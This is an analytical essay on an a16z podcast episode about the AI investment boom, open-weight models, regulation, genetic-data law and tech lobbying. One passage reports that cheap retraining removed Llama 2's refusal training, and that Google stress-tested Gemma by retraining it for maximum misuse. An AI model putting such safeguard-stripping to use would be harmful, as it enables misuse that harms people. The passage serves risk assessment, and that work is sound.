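Horowitz's main lesson from the internet years is that investors will fund too much of everything. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and many of them went bankrupt, but people eventually used the fibre. He expects chips and data centres to be scarce for a long time and then too plentiful, at which point some chip companies will fail.

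He credits this pattern to Carlota Perez, an economist who studied technological revolutions since the 1770s. In her account, speculators pay for the first rush of building, a crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the whole economy. Andreessen recommends her book but thinks the theory works less well than it used to. Neither host mentions that, in Perez's theory, prosperity after the crash depends on governments restraining finance and building new institutions.

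Technology shares had a crash of sorts in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, which would risk a shortage of data centres rather than a glut.

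Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of chips rather than a glut, which would leave chips idle and make them cheaper to rent. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic's costly short-notice rentals in the third quarter also suggest scarcity. On 18 November, two weeks after the worst day for shares, a guide to AI chips listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply.

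Demand for AI grew faster than the capacity to run it, even though that capacity was expanding quickly. The largest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending after GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its raw computing power (which rose 2.6-fold) because newer chips are better suited to the work.

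All of this fits Horowitz's forecast, since he expected the shortage to come first. But he gave no date for the glut, so the forecast is hard to disprove. The shortage could also end abruptly. AI developers pay for some of their computing with investors' money, and if investors cut that funding, the developers would have to train fewer models and rent fewer chips.

The infrastructure left over from this boom may be less useful than the fibre left over from the 1990s. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry far more traffic years later, after engineers improved the equipment at either end. AI chips age much faster because each new generation does the same work for less money and electricity. Data centre buildings and their power connections should last longer than the chips.

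### Who pays for a bust

Both hosts defend speculation. Andreessen says that railways, radio, television and lasers all had bubbles, because nobody can know in advance which uses of a new technology will succeed. Venture capitalists assume that half of their companies will fail, because after sixty years nobody has worked out how to fund only the other half. He adds that a society in which new technology inspired no speculation would have to be deeply pessimistic, and that such societies are generally worse off. Horowitz points out that Amazon, eBay and Google all came out of the internet bubble. He asks why anyone would be angry if people with "excess money" lose some of it trying to improve the world instead of spending it on mansions and boats.

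This is a strong defence of venture capital. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten startups, and five return nothing, four return $1 million each and one returns $30 million. The fund has more than tripled its money despite the failures. But someone who lends money to build a data centre gets back at most the loan plus interest, so no single success can make up for the loans that go bad.

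Debt also shifts some of the risk to lenders. The owners of a $10 billion data centre might put in $2 billion and borrow the rest. If it turns out to be worth only $6 billion, the owners lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders lose a quarter of what they lent. Those lenders may be banks, or insurers and pension funds investing other people's savings.

A real example comes from Meta, on whose board Andreessen sat. In October 2025 it announced a $27 billion venture with funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to build a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and raised part of the money by selling debt to Pimco, a large bond manager, and others. Meta leases the site and can leave after four years. If it leaves early and the site has lost too much value, Meta must pay compensation up to a cap. Losses above the cap fall first on Blue Owl's investors and then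 on the bondholders, some of whom may not have intended to invest in AI.

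## Open models and regulation

The hosts' opinions on regulation follow from how they expect the AI industry to develop. The last listener question is about what AI today has in common with the early web. Andreessen thinks they have little in common, because the internet was a network and AI is a computer.

A network becomes more useful to its members as other people join. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty. This is why internet startups fought to grow first and why a few of them became so dominant. A computer can take in data, process it and put out a result even if nobody else owns one. Andreessen calls a language model a new kind of computer, one that may answer the same question differently each time or refuse to answer.

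### Many models or a few

Andreessen expects AI models to spread as computers did, across every size, price and privacy policy, and to support far more than "a couple of companies". The first mainframes filled buildings, and he puts their price at $50 million, compared with $500,000 for minicomputers, $2,500 for PCs, $500 for smartphones and a penny for the chip in a thermostat. These prices are rough; the PDP-8, a popular early minicomputer, cost about $18,000 in 1965. The big machines remained in use, so the industry now looks like a pyramid, with a few supercomputers at the top and billions of tiny chips at the bottom.

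Andreessen mocks people who expect only a few god models by quoting Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM as saying that the world might never need more than five computers. Andreessen believes the quotation is genuine, but nobody has found a record of it. IBM traces the story to a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where Watson's son described a sales trip for a single machine, the IBM 701. The true story supports Andreessen's argument about as well as the legend does, since the company had expected five orders and got 18.

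The weak point in his argument is the step from many models to many companies. People bought hundreds of millions of PCs, yet for years Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90% of them. Millions of people can also use the same god model over the internet without owning it, which spreads the cost of training over more answers and favours the biggest suppliers.

Andreessen was right about the variety. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026), about 260 times as many as the smallest Phi-3. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the small Phi-3 model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory and fits on a phone. At the same compression, Large 4 needs 500 gigabytes and a server with several AI chips, so few people can run it even though anyone may download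 it.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, shows why a customer might want more than one size of model. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, The Rundown AI, 2026). A customer who tried Ergo on every task and passed only the failures to Opus would pay 45% of the cost of using Opus throughout (10% for Ergo plus 35% for Opus), and should get at least as many tasks done. This only works if the customer has a cheap way to spot the failures.

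In the episode, Horowitz groups Mistral and Llama with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and says only people who study them can tell them apart. The top group was narrower than he expected by December 2026, when the strongest models were all closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

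Horowitz also discusses lock-in, which is whatever makes it hard for a customer to change supplier. Companies kept buying from IBM because their staff had learned to use IBM's machines, and he thinks Apple keeps its phone customers for a similar reason. AI is the easiest computer to use because people can talk to it in English, so customers may be free to pick whichever model suits each task. He calls this an open question, which seems right. Cursor was able to build on a Chinese model when it needed to, but a company that has spent a year testing its software with one model has to repeat much of that work to switch, and a personal assistant that has adapted to its owner's habits is hard to replace.

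### The charge against Google and Microsoft

If AI is going to be a pyramid of many models, a law that allowed only the models at the top would do a great deal of damage. Horowitz fears such a law. He says the internet began wonderfully open and then closed, with Google owning how people find things. He worries that "misguided regulation" could now force AI into the hands of the same companies and leave America at a huge disadvantage to China. His example doesn't fit this fear very well, because Google won control of search without any law restricting its rivals. AI could close in the same way if developers stopped publishing their weights.

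He then accuses companies of claiming to have created an alien they cannot control, continuing to build it as fast as they can, and asking the government to stop it from being open. He calls this "literally the current position of Google and Microsoft" and "the darkest side of capitalism". The hosts attribute the position to a desire for monopoly. a16z used the accusation to open the June version.

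Both companies had stated their positions in writing exactly four weeks before the recording. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, had asked for opinions on open-weight models and received 332 comments.

Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) says the benefits of many open models still significantly outweigh their risks. It urges caution about restricting releases before anyone has defined the dangers precisely. It also proposes that the company closest to the end user should usually be responsible for misuse, which would protect developers who publish weights. But Google expects some future models to be so capable that there should be a "strong presumption" against releasing them openly. It suggests that developers first offer their most capable models through a controlled service for an extended period, and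 consider publishing the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong.

Microsoft (2024) told NTIA that regulating open-source development directly would be difficult and would probably hamper research. It preferred voluntary standards and laws against harmful uses. Its main exception was models that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These models, whether open or closed, might need a licence or export controls.

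Neither company was asking the government to ban open models, so Horowitz's accusation is false as stated. Both had also published open weights. Google had released its Gemma models in February, and Andreessen had cited Microsoft's Phi-3 as a sign of progress about fifty minutes before the accusation. These were small models, though, and a company that releases them may still hope that nobody releases large ones.

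Horowitz would have had a better case against Microsoft's 2023 proposals. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published that May, called for a new regulator to license "highly capable" models and the data centres that run them. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, have outside experts test their models, and keep monitoring them after release. Microsoft said it wanted the rules to cover only a few frontier models and leave the rest of the "rich ecosystem" alone.

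Although a licence is not a ban, these conditions would have had much the same effect on a powerful open model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor every copy or ensure it runs in a licensed data centre. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a highly capable model. Fourteen months later, in July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of roughly that standard. If the threshold had stayed at GPT-4's level, Meta could not have met the conditions.

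Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), backed licensing in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, but listed its effect on open-source models among the details Congress had to consider deeply. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported critics' fears of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to their own advantage.

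Regulatory capture can happen without a ban, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If complying with a licence costs $5 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but all of it for a startup that brings in $5 million. Nineteen days before they recorded the "State of AI" episode, the hosts had devoted an episode to politics, *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). In it, they discuss why the political interests of "Big Tech" conflict with a good technological future, and why AI needs to be decentralised. The outburst in the "State of AI" episode is a short, angry version of that argument.

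It leaves out OpenAI, even though Microsoft's licensing proposal endorsed one that Sam Altman had made to Congress a week earlier. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, was less specific in its comments to NTIA. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the firm warned against claims about the risks of open models from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition", a description that could apply equally to OpenAI and Google.

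### Why published weights worry people

The hosts never explain why someone might in good faith want to keep a powerful model closed. The main reason is that nobody can recall published weights. A developer who finds that its closed model helps criminals can block certain requests, close accounts or switch the model off. An open-weight developer can stop offering the download, but anyone who already has a copy can keep and share it.

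Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone with the weights can adjust them again. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid this training in Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200. Google told NTIA that it had tested Gemma for this risk by retraining the model to behave as badly as possible and measuring how dangerous it became. The results gave no cause for concern, but such a test covers only misuse that the testers think of.

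Stanford HAI (2024), a university research institute, gave the best general reply. It told NTIA to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and search engines. If a model only repeats instructions already on the web, publishing it adds almost no danger. Google made the same point about search engines. Open weights also let independent researchers inspect a model for faults, and let a hospital run one without sending patients' records to another company.

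Marginal risk changes as models improve, so an argument that was sound for Phi-3 may fail for a model that can find unknown security flaws. The Next Web (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to pull Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. Fable 5 was back online in July. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have reached copies people had already downloaded. The order would also worry a16z, because critics thought the government had in effect created a licensing system without publishing its rules.

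The hosts reply that a company that really feared its product would stop making it. This is a fair test of sincerity, but a company may believe both that AI is dangerous and that rivals will build it anyway. If it stopped alone, it would lose its business without making anyone much safer, and a law that bound everyone would solve that problem. The hosts' argument is strongest against a company that wants to restrict only publication. It is weaker against Microsoft, whose 2023 plan would also have applied to closed models, including those of its partner OpenAI.

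The hosts add that Chinese spies can steal the companies' chip plans without anyone noticing for six months. The complaint had some basis, since American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI chip secrets in March 2024. But poor security is a reason to improve security rather than to publish model weights, because a thief gives a closed model's weights to one buyer or government, while publication gives them to everyone, including China.

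Horowitz's stronger point about China is that if Americans cannot publish good models, the world will build on Chinese ones. That has partly happened without the ban he feared. Chinese developers took the lead in open weights while American companies were free to publish theirs, so regulation cannot explain the Chinese lead. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative, and a ban would make it harder for Amazon and others to catch up.

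### The genetic-data law

The hosts treat the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 as well-intentioned but harmful. Horowitz says that matching everyone's genes to their illnesses would be "the healthcare oil", and that the law has "locked up all this data" to stop insurers from overcharging some people. He thinks the law will probably cause more deaths than the rest of American health policy prevents.

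The law forbids health insurers to refuse customers or set premiums on the basis of genetic information, which includes family medical history. They may not demand a genetic test or collect genetic information in order to price a policy. Employers face similar limits. The law does not cover life insurance, so it wouldn't affect the hosts' own example, an insurer that takes blood tests and wants to know when its customers will die. (Some states, including Florida, have added limits on life insurers.)

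The law also doesn't stop researchers from using genetic data. Universities, hospitals and drug companies can match volunteers' genes to their medical records, and health insurers can invite customers to take a genetic test for research, as long as they don't use the results to set prices. By early 2024 the government's All of Us programme had made about 245,000 complete genomes available to researchers, with health records for many of the volunteers. Privacy rules, the need for consent, and hospital record systems that can't exchange data are much bigger obstacles than this law.

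The law may even have increased the supply of data. Congress passed it partly because people were avoiding genetic tests and research for fear of what insurers would do with the results. Its effect on their behaviour was probably modest, since surveys have found that most Americans don't know it exists.

Horowitz would rather allow the data to be shared freely and have the government subsidise people with a high risk of illness. That could work, but repealing the 2008 law would achieve little by itself, because the Affordable Care Act already stops insurers from charging ill people more for cover they buy themselves.

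Andreessen asks whether insurance could survive perfect prediction. If one person in ten will need treatment costing $100,000 and nobody knows who it will be, all ten will gladly pay $10,000 each. Once everybody knows, the nine healthy people have no reason to join and the tenth faces the whole bill. Horowitz replies that American health insurance is already a poor way to pay for routine care, and that the country should pay for care directly. He would not hold people responsible for their genes, but he would reward them for healthy behaviour. Better genetic prediction strengthens the case for public subsidies, but also for the ban on genetic pricing, which keeps people with different genetic risks in the same insurance pool.

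### Lobbying and elections, 2024 to 2026

The hosts soon turned their complaints into a political programme. In July 2024 they published "The Little Tech Agenda", a manifesto for startups, and discussed it in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), where they said they would support Donald Trump. In its report of 30 July, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This advice suited a16z and was close to what Google and Microsoft had recommended.

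California came closer to passing the kind of law that a16z feared. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Hardly any startups spend that much on one model, but a16z argued that the bill would still hurt startups because companies such as Meta would stop publishing weights if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. Legislators eased this problem by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled.

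Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Google's opposition is modest evidence that it was not trying to stop open models, since a16z expected the bill to stop them. The evidence is only modest because the bill would have regulated Google's own models too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky.

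On 1 November 2024, less than six months after the episode came out, Andreessen and Horowitz signed a joint statement with Brad Smith and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. They supported open-source AI and said regulation should deal with misuse of the technology. The hosts discussed the statement four days later in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Microsoft's position had changed a lot since its 2023 licensing plan, but only a little since its comments to NTIA in March 2024. A month after those comments, Horowitz had accused the company of being willing to destroy the country for extra profit.

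a16z kept the principle and found new opponents. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, speaking as the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, argue that the law should punish harmful uses and leave model development alone. In *David Sacks* (Sacks, 2025), another a16z episode, the White House's AI adviser discusses a "regulatory capture playbook" that "certain AI companies" were promoting. Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of this a few weeks earlier.

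The firm also put money into elections. In August 2025 it helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another large donor. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so his alliance with a16z is easier to understand as a shared dislike of regulation than as a defence of open weights.

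The spending seems to have achieved little. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring AI safety did well. It found little sign that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests, so the result may reflect the swing to the Democrats more than voters' views on open models. Transformer expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress, though Trump would still need to sign it.

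Horowitz had returned to the subject that summer in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview about a growing push to restrict open models. He argued that open models were critical to security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few laboratories dominated AI.

Two current proposals in Washington could restrict open models along with closed ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced models. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill's list of forbidden traits is broad enough to cover existing systems. Anthropic has circulated a much milder draft, which would let the government block a model only after showing a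 court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, 2026). For an open-weight model, the government would have to win that case before the developer published the weights.

Chip restrictions may affect open models sooner than either proposal. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those data centres. Developers anywhere who build on its Kimi models would then wait longer for a better version.
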